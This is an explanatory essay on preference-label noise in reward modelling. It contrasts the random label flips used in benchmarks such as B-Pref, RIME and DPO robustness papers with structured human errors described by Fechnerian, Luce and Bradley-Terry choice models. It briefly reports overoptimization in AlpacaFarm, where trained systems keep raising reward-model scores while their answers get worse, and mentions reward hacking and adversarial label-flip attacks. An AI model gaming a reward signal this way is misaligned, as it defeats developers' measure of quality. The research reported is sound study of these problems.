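# How real human preference errors differ from the random label flips used in benchmarks

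## Preference labels and the main models of noisy choice

Developers of chatbots, robots and other AI systems often train them on human comparisons. A person picks the better of two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and the choice is recorded as a preference label. Public collections hold hundreds of thousands of these labels. People choose inconsistently and sometimes wrongly, so researchers have designed training methods to tolerate mistakes in the labels. They usually test these methods by reversing a fixed share of labels at random, with the same probability for every pair. But economists and psychologists, who began studying noisy choice decades earlier, describe errors that vary with the pair, the context, the person and the effort. Comparing random flips with human errors requires a definition of error and a few models of how people choose.

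### From a comparison to a reward model

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot how to respond to a professor's email about a delayed assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology, a reason and a new deadline. The other advises the student to claim to have been busy, since professors have to deal with it. A human labeller prefers the polite answer, and the dataset records the question, the winner and the loser, but not how much better the winner was.

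Labels of this kind also work for behaviour that is hard to describe in words. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used them to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. They could pick the better clip, mark the two as equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the data.

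A reward model turns such labels into scores. It is usually a neural network that takes an output A and returns a number r(A). The developer links scores to choices with a formula for the probability that a judge picks A over B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Fitting then adjusts the network to give high probability to the judges' choices. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the recorded choice. If A scores one point above B, the formula gives A a 73 percent chance, so the penalty is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for a label favoring B. With a five-point gap, the penalty is almost zero for A and about 5 for B, so a single contrary label on an apparently easy pair strongly affects the scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between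 scores.

Once the scores fit, the developer trains the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. No person looks at most of those outputs, so the reward model stands in for the judges. If it has learned their errors along with their preferences, the system will be trained to satisfy both. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models tend to memorise wrong labels. It estimates that wrong labels make up 1.4 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6 percent of HelpSteer, 39 percent of HH-RLHF and 48 percent of SHP, all public preference datasets. If every flagged label in SHP were wrong, its labels would be little better than coin tosses. Careless annotators alone are unlikely to explain such a wide range, and much of it must depend on what counts as a wrong label.

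### Wrong by what standard?

Researchers measure error against a known reward function, the judge's own considered preference, or the majority of judges, so the same label can be correct by one standard and wrong by another.

When a programmer has written a task's reward function, anyone can compute which of two clips earns more. Christiano and colleagues used this to build what they called a synthetic oracle, a program that replaces the person and always picks the clip with the higher reward. This gives an exact standard for judging labels, but nobody has a formula for the value of advice about a professor's email. Even in simulation, the standard is open to argument. On some tasks, agents that learned from human labels did better than agents trained on the task's real reward, perhaps because the human judgements amounted to a reward that was easier to learn from. Some labels that would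 count as errors under the real reward may therefore have helped the agents learn.

A subtler standard for error is the judge's own considered preference. The statistician Leonard Savage, after reversing one of his own choices between gambles, wrote "I have corrected an error", although he granted that in the ordinary sense a preference cannot be wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this idea experimentally. They first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to obey. One was transitivity, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. About 85 percent wanted such rules, while only about 10 percent accepted deliberately absurd versions of them. The participants then chose between lotteries, and the experimenters showed them where their choices broke a rule they had adopted. People changed their lottery choices to fit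 the rule in 47 percent of these conflicts, gave up the rule in 13 percent, and kept both in just over a third. So roughly half of the violations were mistakes by the chooser's own standards, but an observer who saw only the choices could not have identified which ones.

For chatbot data, developers usually have several annotators judge each pair of responses, treat the majority's choice as correct, and count dissenting labels as noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the disagreement this discards. It found diverging preferences on about 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs, and on 24 percent in HelpSteer2, which had three to five annotators per pair.

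One of their MultiPref examples shows how the standards can disagree about which labels are errors. A user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and gets one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Suppose that three annotators choose the long answer and the fourth, who wants a quick reply, chooses the short one and would do so again after reflection. The fourth label is an error by the majority standard but correct by the annotator's own considered preference. It would also be correct under a scripted reward that scored only brevity, and the other three labels would be errors.

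The opposite case occurs in real annotation records. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed. One item paired a text saying that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator first labeled this a contradiction but later rejected that label, while two of the other three accepted it.

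Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only if everyone who gave it later rejects their own reasons for it. Over the whole study, annotators stood by 89 percent of their own explanations, and a majority of their colleagues accepted 83 percent, but the study still found errors on 188 of the 500 items. Annotators saw their colleagues' explanations before judging their own, so some may have been persuaded to abandon a defensible reading. Even so, the procedure is one of the few that can distinguish a mistake from an honest disagreement, which a majority vote cannot do.

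Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement over chatbot answers to taste or vague requests. Over 75 percent of disagreements involved matters such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Faults in the answers themselves, which an annotator might miss, played a part in 14 percent of the MultiPref cases and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases. These shares rest on the researchers' own reading of a sample of pairs. They did not ask the dissenters whether they stood by their choices, so some apparent differences in taste may be slips. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) provides other evidence that disagreement follows a pattern. In a case study where annotators also judged one another's labels, certain pairs of people consistently agreed or consistently clashed, which independent slips would not produce.

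Genuine errors can also be structured, meaning that their probability or direction depends on the pair, the context or the judge. Difficulty-dependent errors are more frequent on hard pairs but do not systematically favour either side. Directional errors favour a feature that the judge would not endorse as a reason. For example, an annotator makes a directional error if they pick the 356-word answer because its length looks like diligence, but would disown that reason if asked. An annotator who picks it because they want the detail gives the same label without making an error.

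### Four models of a noisy chooser

The main models of noisy choice differ in where the randomness enters. The utility of option A, written u(A), is its value to the person choosing, and P(A, B) is the probability that the person picks A over B.

**Constant-error model.** The person has a fixed preference but slips at the same rate ε on every pair, as if the hand trembled:

P(A, B) = 1 − ε if u(A) > u(B), and ε if u(A) < u(B)

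**Fechnerian model.** The probability of choosing an option rises with its utility advantage:

P(A, B) = F(u(A) − u(B))

Here F is an increasing function with F(x) = 1 − F(−x), so two equally good options each win half the time. The name comes from Gustav Fechner, who studied how people perceive differences between physical stimuli. In the version by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the impression each option makes fluctuates from moment to moment, and the person picks whichever seems better at the time. If the fluctuations are normally distributed, F is a normal cumulative distribution function.

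**Luce model.** Each option has a positive weight w, and the person chooses it in proportion to that weight:

P(A, B) = w(A) / [w(A) + w(B)]

The same rule covers larger menus, with the weights of all the options in the denominator.

**Random preference model.** The person has several complete orderings of the options in mind, draws one for each decision and follows it without error:

P(A, B) = the total probability of the orderings that place A above B

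Two of these formulas are closer than they look. Any positive weight is the exponential of some number, so set w(A) = exp(u(A)) in Luce's rule and divide top and bottom by exp(u(A)):

P(A, B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))]

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the utility difference, so for pairs Luce's rule is a Fechnerian model in which F is logistic. In Thurstone's terms, Luce's axiom for pairs is equivalent to assuming that differences between impressions follow a logistic distribution instead of a normal one (Yellott, 1977). Yellott credits Adams and Messick with showing in 1957 that only the logistic distribution gives this equivalence.

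With r in place of u, this is also the formula used to fit reward models, where it is called the Bradley–Terry model. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 without knowing that Zermelo had done so in 1928, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023). Zeng and colleagues derive it another way, by adding to each option's reward an independent random term from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. A developer who fits a reward model in the standard way therefore assumes that human mistakes are common on close pairs and that their rate falls toward zero as the gap in reward grows.

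### Random flips are the constant-error model

Benchmarks often generate their labels from a different theory. A scripted teacher is a program that replaces the human labeler and produces preference labels from a known reward function. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built a set of these in *B-Pref* to test how robots learn from preferences. Their "Mistake" teacher picks whichever of two clips has the higher total reward, then reverses its answer with probability 0.1. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a training method for noisy labels, defines its mistake teacher the same way.

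When A has a higher reward than B, the teacher always picks A before any labels are flipped. After flipping, the label favours A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, regardless of the size of the reward difference. This is exactly the constant-error formula with reward in place of utility, and it applies to every benchmark that starts from perfect labels and flips a fixed share of them. Flipping labels that people gave adds constant error to whatever errors the labels already contained.

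Some papers state the noise as a chance of answering at random, which is easy to misread. Christiano and colleagues, when fitting their reward model, assumed a 10 percent chance that the human responds uniformly at random. Half of those random answers land on the right option by luck, so the flip rate is 5 percent. Their choice formula becomes

P(A over B) = 0.05 + 0.90 × (the Bradley-Terry probability)

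They made the change because they thought human raters have a constant probability of error, which does not shrink to zero even when the difference in reward is extreme. This early and influential reward model therefore already combined two theories, Luce's for close pairs and constant error for easy ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also models a Bradley-Terry judgement followed by a possible flip, but lets the chance of a flip vary with the content of the pair. It attributes the flips to outside causes such as distraction or tampering rather than to the judgement itself, though the labels may not be enough to tell these two sources of error apart.

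### Three pairs, worked through

Suppose three pairs of answers have utility gaps of 1, 3 and 5. The constant-error rate is 10 percent, as in B-Pref, and the normal curve has the same spread as the logistic. An error means choosing the answer with lower utility.

The random preference model needs more detail because a utility gap alone does not determine its error rate. In this example, the judge ranks answers by accuracy 70 percent of the time, by brevity 20 percent and by tone 10 percent, and the gaps measure differences in accuracy. Brevity and tone both favour the less accurate answer in the small-gap pair, only tone does in the medium-gap pair, and all three criteria favour the more accurate answer in the large-gap pair.

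| Model | Small gap (1) | Medium gap (3) | Large gap (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-error, ε = 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fechnerian, normal curve | 29.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Luce (Bradley-Terry) | 26.9% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Luce with 5% flips | 29.2% | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Random preference | 30% | 10% | 0% |

Averaged over the three pairs, Luce's rule gives an error rate of 10.8 percent, so close to the constant-error rate that someone who only counted wrong labels could hardly tell the two apart. But under Luce's rule, more than four-fifths of the errors are on the small-gap pair, compared with one-third under constant error.

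The rates in the random preference row fall because of the details of the example. If brevity had favoured the less accurate answer in the large-gap pair, the rate for that pair would have been 20 percent. The model does require that a person never errs when one option ranks higher in every ordering. The word "error" also fits this model poorly, since each choice correctly follows the ordering the judge had in mind at the time.

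Outside a simulation, nobody can observe these error rates directly, but researchers can ask the same person twice. The reversal rate is the share of pairs on which the second answer differs from the first. If the two answers are independent and the error rate on a pair is e, the chance of a reversal is 2e(1 − e). Constant error then predicts 18 percent on all three pairs, while Luce's rule predicts 39, 9 and 1 percent. Reversals are common enough to make this test practical. *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025), a textbook on these models, calls their share substantial whether the two trials are minutes or days apart.

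### How three choice probabilities fit together

The models also differ in what they allow when three options meet in pairs. Suppose a judge picks i over j 60 percent of the time and j over k 80 percent of the time. How often should the judge pick i over k? He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, use these numbers to set out three conditions, known together as stochastic transitivity:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires more than 50 percent. The favourite has to stay the favourite.
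- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires more than 60 percent, the smaller of the two given probabilities.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires more than 80 percent, the larger of the two.

Every Fechnerian model satisfies the strong condition, because the utility gap between i and k is the sum of the other two gaps and so exceeds both. Luce's rule also fixes the exact probability that i beats k, because odds multiply under it. Odds of 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1 give 6 to 1, or 86 percent. The constant-error model cannot produce this triple, because it allows only one error rate. The random preference model can violate even the weak condition. If a person is equally likely to use the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B two times in three and B beats C two times in three, but A beats C only one time in three.

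An old example, which He and Natenzon trace to Georgescu-Roegen and to Savage, suggests why strong transitivity may be too strict. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony and would pick either half the time. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell, and always chooses it over the first. Strong transitivity then requires the child to always choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony too. A child who still hesitates between those two does not fit any Fechnerian model, including the Bradley-Terry model behind most reward models. The moderate utility model was designed for such cases. It divides the utility difference by how differentiated the two options are, so the bell can determine the choice between two bicycles but have little effect on the choice between a bicycle and a pony.

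## How benchmarks simulate human error

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error in their reward model, but their synthetic oracle made no errors. They assumed that 10 percent of answers are random, which limits how much any one label can matter. Every choice then has a probability of at least 5 percent, so a label that contradicts a five-point gap in predicted reward carries a penalty of 2.9 instead of about 5, and no penalty can exceed 3.0. Experiments with an error-free oracle cannot test this protection, and later researchers began to corrupt the labels deliberately.

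### B-Pref's scripted teachers

B-Pref uses a single labelling program with adjustable settings. For each pair of clips, the program of Lee and colleagues goes through four steps:

1. If even the better clip earns less than a skip threshold, it discards the pair.
2. If the two clips' rewards differ by less than an equality threshold, it labels them equally good.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference from the Bradley-Terry formula. A rationality constant β multiplies the rewards, so the better clip almost always wins when β is high, and the choice is a coin toss when β is zero. A discount factor γ gives less weight to earlier moments in the clip.
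4. It reverses the result with probability ε.

The perfect teacher, called Oracle, has an infinite β and no other imperfections. Each of the other five changes one setting.

| Teacher | Change from Oracle | Resulting labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stoc | β = 1 | Wrong more often on close pairs, as in Luce's model |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Wrong equally often on every pair |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Favour the clip that ends better |
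| Skip | Skip threshold above zero | Missing when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Equality threshold above zero | Ties on close pairs |

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps before the end of a clip counts about a third as much as one at the end. Myopic is therefore the only teacher here with a systematic bias, which favors clips with higher rewards near the end. Skip and Equal provide less information but never label the worse clip as better.

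Lee and colleagues trained two learning algorithms with each teacher. Both did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, skipped pairs and ties were more useful than perfect labels. The tests changed one setting at a time, which isolates the effect of each error, but a real annotator can be careless, short-sighted and unsure in the same session. The program can also combine the settings, although Lee and colleagues did not test this.

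Later papers differ in which teachers they keep. *RIME* concentrates on Mistake because it did severe damage across B-Pref's tasks, and reasons that a solution to the hardest case should carry over to easier ones. But the teachers differ in which pairs they get wrong as well as in severity, so a solution for Mistake need not carry over to the others. *RIME* includes one comparison with Oracle, Skip, Equal and Myopic, but it leaves out Stoc, which Lee and colleagues had also found harmful and which is the only teacher that errs the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes people do.

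Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, kept all five imperfect teachers. Their scripted users rate single clips as good or bad, and the program picks one of the five noise types for each label. At the two intensities they tested, the noise altered 16 and 28 percent of labels. They say researchers often inject such noise to make studies with scripted labellers more credible. Their mixture is more varied than random flips, but no simulated user has a lasting bad habit, because one who is short-sighted on one clip may be careless on the next.

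### How RIME filters and corrects labels

RIME repeatedly checks the labels against its own reward model while the robot is still learning. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. When a label names a clear winner, this equals the ordinary logarithmic training penalty. The method works as follows:

1. Suppose the penalty on every correct label is at most ρ. The model must then give the better clip a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the other.
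2. A reversed label names that other clip, so its penalty is at least −ln(1 − exp(−ρ)), or roughly −ln ρ + ρ/2. If ρ is 0.1, correct labels cost at most 0.1 and reversed ones at least 2.35.
3. RIME sets ρ to the largest penalty among the labels it trusted in the previous update and computes a threshold from it. It then raises the threshold by a multiple of the standard deviation of the divergences, because the robot keeps producing unfamiliar clips on which even correct labels look surprising. The multiple falls from 3 to 1 during training.
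4. Labels below the threshold train the reward model. RIME reverses any label whose divergence exceeds 3 ln 10, about 6.9, and trains on the reversed version. At that point the model gives the recorded choice a probability of less than 0.1 percent. Labels between the two limits sit out the update.

This kind of filter needs a reasonable model from the start. RIME therefore gives the reward model a "warm start" by pre-training it to predict how unfamiliar each of the robot's states is, the same signal that drives the robot's early exploration.

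The first step assumes that wrong labels have a higher loss than correct ones, and this is the assumption that matters most for human errors. If two clips are equally good, an accurate model gives each a 50 percent chance, so either label has a loss of 0.69 and the filter can't distinguish a mistake from a correct answer. The filter is good at finding errors on easy pairs, where random flips are as common as anywhere else. If people err mainly on close pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, most of their errors are where the filter is weakest.

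RIME works well under random flips. It was tested against PEBBLE, the algorithm it builds on, across six simulated tasks and five flip rates of up to 30 percent. Averaged over the flip rates, RIME's robot pressed a button 86 percent of the time, against 50 percent for PEBBLE, and swept an object into a hole 52 percent of the time, against 19 percent. The two performed about equally on a running task. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points on the sweeping task.

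But the number of labels behind those averages changes with the flip rate. RIME gave every algorithm twice as many labels once the flip rate reached 20 percent, and on one task four times as many at 30 percent. RIME also reports tests with a fixed number of labels, which show how much of the tolerance comes from the extra labels.

| Task | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 30% flips, twice the labels |
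|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (reward earned) | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped (reward earned) | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Button press (success) | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

On a hammering task, success fell from 46.5 percent at a 10 percent flip rate to 1.8 percent at 30 percent. RIME therefore appears to tolerate 20 percent random flips on most of these tasks, and 30 percent on some of them if the number of labels is doubled.

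The paper also reports results with parts of the method removed one at a time. On the button task with 30 percent flips, PEBBLE alone succeeded 22 percent of the time. Filtering and reversal raised this to 65 percent without the warm start, and all three together reached 80 percent. Without reversal, the success rate was 51 percent, so correcting labels improved results well beyond what discarding them achieved.

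In a small trial, five students with no robotics background judged clips of a robot learning backflips. Nearly 40 percent of their labels disagreed with an expert-written reward function, yet RIME learned the backflip from 100 labels and clearly beat PEBBLE. Random flips at a rate of 30 percent had made RIME fail on some tasks, so the trial suggests that an error rate alone predicts little about how hard labels are to learn from. The RIME paper calls for simulated noise closer to human noise.

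### Noise in language-model papers

Most recent robustness papers on language models modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but it scores an answer by how much more likely the model is to write it than a fixed reference copy is.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls randomly flipping the labels of a fixed share of pairs a "standard protocol". Papers commonly flip at most 30 or 40 percent. *TUR-DPO* (2026) flips up to 30 percent and describes the result as realistic annotation noise. With 20 percent flipped, its method kept 89 percent of its original win rate, while DPO kept 81 percent. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) flips up to 40 percent and gives the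 true flip rate to robust DPO, a rival method that needs it to correct its loss. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) flips 30 and 60 percent. At 60 percent, most labels are reversed, so a learner with no other information should learn to prefer the worse answers.

Papers usually justify the flip rate by citing real data. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 20 to 40 percent and tests at 20 and 40. A textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), puts most real annotation noise at 5 to 20 percent. The two ranges overlap only at 20 percent, and the estimates for public datasets quoted earlier ran from 1.4 to 48 percent. Even a correct rate would only measure how many labels are wrong, and the assumption that those errors are spread evenly comes from the simulation.

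Benchmarks also apply the flips to labels that already contain errors. If 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates, flipping a random 20 percent would raise the share of wrong labels only to 43 percent, because some flips would correct existing errors. A method whose performance barely drops in such a test has therefore been tested against only four extra percentage points of error. *Optimal Transport* reduces the problem by using three datasets in which it estimates little noise. It creates its correct labels by splitting ratings at their average, so a response just above the average counts as definitely good.

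A method can do well under random flips without finding the flipped labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) proposes a filter similar to RIME's for language models. It reinforces a label when the model being trained clearly agrees with it and tends to reverse the label when the model clearly disagrees. Pairs on which the model has little preference can count as ties, which keeps them from pushing the model far. This treats close pairs more sensibly than RIME does. PLC-DPO also did well in its own paper's tests with 5 to 30 percent random swaps. But *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that the share of PLC-DPO's corrections that fell on flipped pairs equalled the flip rate, which is the share expected from correcting pairs at random.

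The rival method's results raise a similar doubt. As the flip rate rose from 10 to 30 percent, ordinary DPO's win rate against a copy trained on the original labels fell from 45.9 to 34.5 percent, while the reliability-weighted method's rose from 53.4 to 55.1 percent. Undoing every flip would only recover the original labels, and DPO trained on those would win 50 percent of the time against that copy. The points above 50 must come from something other than repairing the flips, such as a generally better training method or the repair of errors already in the original labels.

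Some papers do test other kinds of error:

- Wang and colleagues report an additional test in an appendix, in which answers with similar scores are more likely to have their labels flipped.
- *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) does something similar with labels that say which of two preferences is stronger, and calls this more realistic than uniform noise.
- *When Human Preferences Flip* tests its content-dependent flips in several settings.
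- *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) adds flips that depend on length and favour shorter answers.
- *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses labels that record how strong a preference is, and shifts them by one level. It calls this noise systematic, but the shift goes up or down with equal probability, so it does not favour either answer overall.
- *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who chooses the flips. It removes or plays down the pairs whose reversal would affect training the most, which also costs some good data.
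- Cho and colleagues corrupt hard pairs, but only to diagnose how their method behaves.

That makes at least seven of the thirteen methods papers from 2025 and 2026 mentioned so far. Papers with unusual noise are easier to find than papers that follow the protocol, so the share across the field is probably lower. Several of the seven treat the alternative as a secondary test, and the main comparisons of Wang and colleagues and of Cho and colleagues use either the original labels or random flips.

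### What random flips do to a reward model

Most of these papers report whether a method still performs best after the flips. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, instead measured how an ordinary reward model changes as the flip rate rises. Wu trained two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF after randomly swapping 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the labels. Wu repeated each condition with several random seeds and tested the models on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

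The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which it scores the preferred answer higher. At a 10 percent flip rate, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. For the smaller model, it was still above 61 percent at a 30 percent flip rate and reached chance only when half the labels were flipped. The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, fell at much lower flip rates. According to Wu's fitted curves, it had halved at a flip rate of 16.3 percent for the smaller model and 32.6 percent for the larger one.

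The reason lies partly in the arithmetic of random flips. If judges pick the better answer with probability p, flipping labels at rate ε changes this to

ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If 90 percent of judges would choose the better of two answers, the corresponding score gap is 2.2. When 10 percent of labels are flipped, the better answer is labelled as preferred 82 percent of the time and the gap shrinks to 1.5. When 30 percent are flipped, it is labelled as preferred 66 percent of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.7. The better answer still scores higher at any flip rate below 50 percent, and accuracy measures only which answer scores higher. With unlimited data, a reward model could therefore lose 70 percent of its margin on this pair without losing accuracy.

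Dilution alone would halve the margin for this pair at a flip rate of about 19 percent, and for very close pairs at 25 percent. Wu's smaller model is not far from that range. If all scores shrank in proportion, a system that picked the highest-scoring answer would still pick the same one, so a halved margin does not mean that the model has lost half of what it learned.

Other measurements show more serious damage. With 10 percent of labels flipped, the smaller model made a different choice on 11 percent of the test pairs than it did when trained on the original labels. Accuracy hardly moved because about 6 percent of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5 percent went from wrong to right. Two training runs on the same labels would probably also differ on some pairs, so the flips may not explain all of these changes. But the share of changed choices rose to 20 percent with 30 percent flips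 and 44 percent with 50 percent flips.

The test labels can also hide damage, because they come from the same annotators as the training labels. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong at random, a two-point drop in real accuracy would be measured as a one-point drop.

Models trained on flipped labels also relied more on answer length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent of labels flipped. The random flips did not favour long answers, so the models probably relied more on this simple cue because the signal of quality was weaker. The smaller model's predictions became less confident. It was confidently right on 39 percent of test pairs when trained on the original labels and on almost none with 50 percent flipped, but confident mistakes did not become more common.

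To test whether this matters in practice, Wu used Best-of-N selection, in which a reward model scores N answers to the same prompt and returns the best. A language model generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, the corrupted reward models selected among them, and the reward model trained on unswapped labels scored the selections. The benefit of selection shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50 percent, where the labels no longer contain any information. For every corrupted model, the highest score it assigned rose as N grew. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization, but it would happen with any scorer, since the highest of 64 scores cannot be lower than the highest of the first 32. The scoring model in this test was also trained on HH-RLHF, so it would miss any error it had learned from the original annotators.

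Wu cites Shen, Sharma and Qin as evidence that reward models withstand random flips at rates below 30 to 40 percent. Wu's experiment qualifies this result, because the models largely keep their accuracy but their scores and some of their choices change. A developer could detect this damage by comparing the model with one trained on clean labels, but someone with only one noisy dataset has no such model. Wu also swapped labels on only the easiest or only the hardest pairs, with quite different results.

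### AlpacaFarm and the best case for random flips

The strongest evidence for random flips comes from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which checked its simulated labels against human ones. The project aimed to let researchers develop training methods cheaply by using language models in place of human annotators. It created 13 simulated annotators from three OpenAI models, using different prompts and examples. Two of the prompts explicitly asked for long or short answers. For training, the project also replaced half of the labels with coin tosses, giving a flip rate of 25 percent.

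AlpacaFarm added noise to its simulated annotators because a single GPT-4 annotator, although accurate, led to the wrong conclusions. The GPT-4 annotator agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65 percent of the time, about as often as another human did (66 percent). But its labels did not reproduce overoptimization, which occurs when a system keeps raising its score from the reward model while its answers get worse. With labels from humans or from AlpacaFarm's noisy pool, win rates rose at first and then fell as the systems pushed the reward higher. With labels from the single GPT-4 annotator, win rates kept rising, and a researcher would have concluded that much more optimization was safe.

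Dubois and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in how much annotators vary. They measured this as the average disagreement between one annotation and the majority of three others:

| Source of labels | Disagreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 annotator | 0.10 |
| 13 simulated annotators, no flips | 0.26 |
| Human annotators | 0.35 |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flips | 0.43 |

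They then tested the two sources of variation separately, using best-of-n selection. Without flips, neither the single GPT-4 annotator nor the pool of 13 produced overoptimization. GPT-4 with flips seemed to produce it, and the pool with flips produced it most strongly. Most of the effect therefore came from the random flips.

AlpacaFarm also ranked training methods and existing models in nearly the same order as the human-based process did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Few other simulations of human error have been tested this way. Adding random flips was useful for choosing between training methods, where relying on a single consistent judge was misleading.

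This experiment provides limited evidence about human errors. The researchers tried flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent and picked 25 because it was the lowest that produced overoptimization, so the resemblance to human data was partly a result of tuning. The flips also raised the amount of disagreement from below the human level to above it. No condition had the same amount of disagreement with the errors concentrated on hard pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether the errors had to be random to produce overoptimization or only had to be numerous.

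AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators also had systematic biases, which the random flips diluted but did not create. They chose the longer answer 64 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for human annotators, and like humans they preferred lists. These shared biases may account for part of AlpacaFarm's realism. The length-dependent flips in *Learning Where It Matters* instead favor shorter answers.

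The methods that AlpacaFarm ranked accurately were general ways of training on preference labels, such as reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, and none of them tried to identify wrong labels. How well a filter like RIME's works depends on which labels are wrong, and the AlpacaFarm experiments did not test whether such filters would rank in the same order under random flips as under human errors.

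## What the proofs of robustness assume

Several papers prove that a training method will learn the right preferences from partly wrong labels. Most of these proofs assume that, on every pair, judges favour the better answer more than half the time. Random flips at any rate below 50 percent meet this condition, but human errors may not.

### Why random flips keep the order

Flipping labels at rate ε changes the share that favour A from P to P′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)P, because (1 − ε)P survive and ε(1 − P) come from flipped labels for B. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

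P′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

If ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so the flips move the probability toward one half but never across it. With enough labels, the majority on each pair still favours the same answer.

The reward gap suffers more. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln[P/(1 − P)]. With 20 percent flips, a fit that ignores them finds these gaps:

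| Original probability | After flips | True gap | Fitted gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 54% |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 2.94 | 1.21 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

Large gaps shrink most because no answer can now win more than 80 percent of its comparisons, which caps the fitted gap at 1.39.

This uneven shrinkage can change the ranking of answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose A is 3 points better than C, B is 1.4 points better than D, and D is 1.4 points better than C, so B is 2.8 points above C and just behind A. Judges compare A with C, B with D, and D with C, but never A with B. With 20 percent flips, the fitted gaps for those three pairs are 1.22, 0.76 and 0.76, which puts B 1.52 points above C and ahead of A. More labels on the same pairs would not correct the ranking. Such indirect rankings are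 common in chatbot data. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that developers typically compare each answer with only one other.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss that undoes the shrinkage. Let L(recorded) be the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label, and L(reversed) the loss with the winner and loser swapped. Robust DPO minimises

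[(1 − ε) L(recorded) − ε L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, write a for the loss on the original label and b for the loss on its opposite. The label survives with probability 1 − ε and flips with probability ε, so the numerator is on average

(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)a − εb] + ε[(1 − ε)b − εa] = [(1 − ε)² − ε²]a = (1 − 2ε)a

The terms in b cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves a. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the ordinary loss on the original labels. For example, if the model scores the right answer one point higher, a is 0.31 and b is 1.31. With 20 percent flips, the corrected loss is −0.02 for an unflipped label and 1.65 for a flipped one, and the weighted average is again 0.31.

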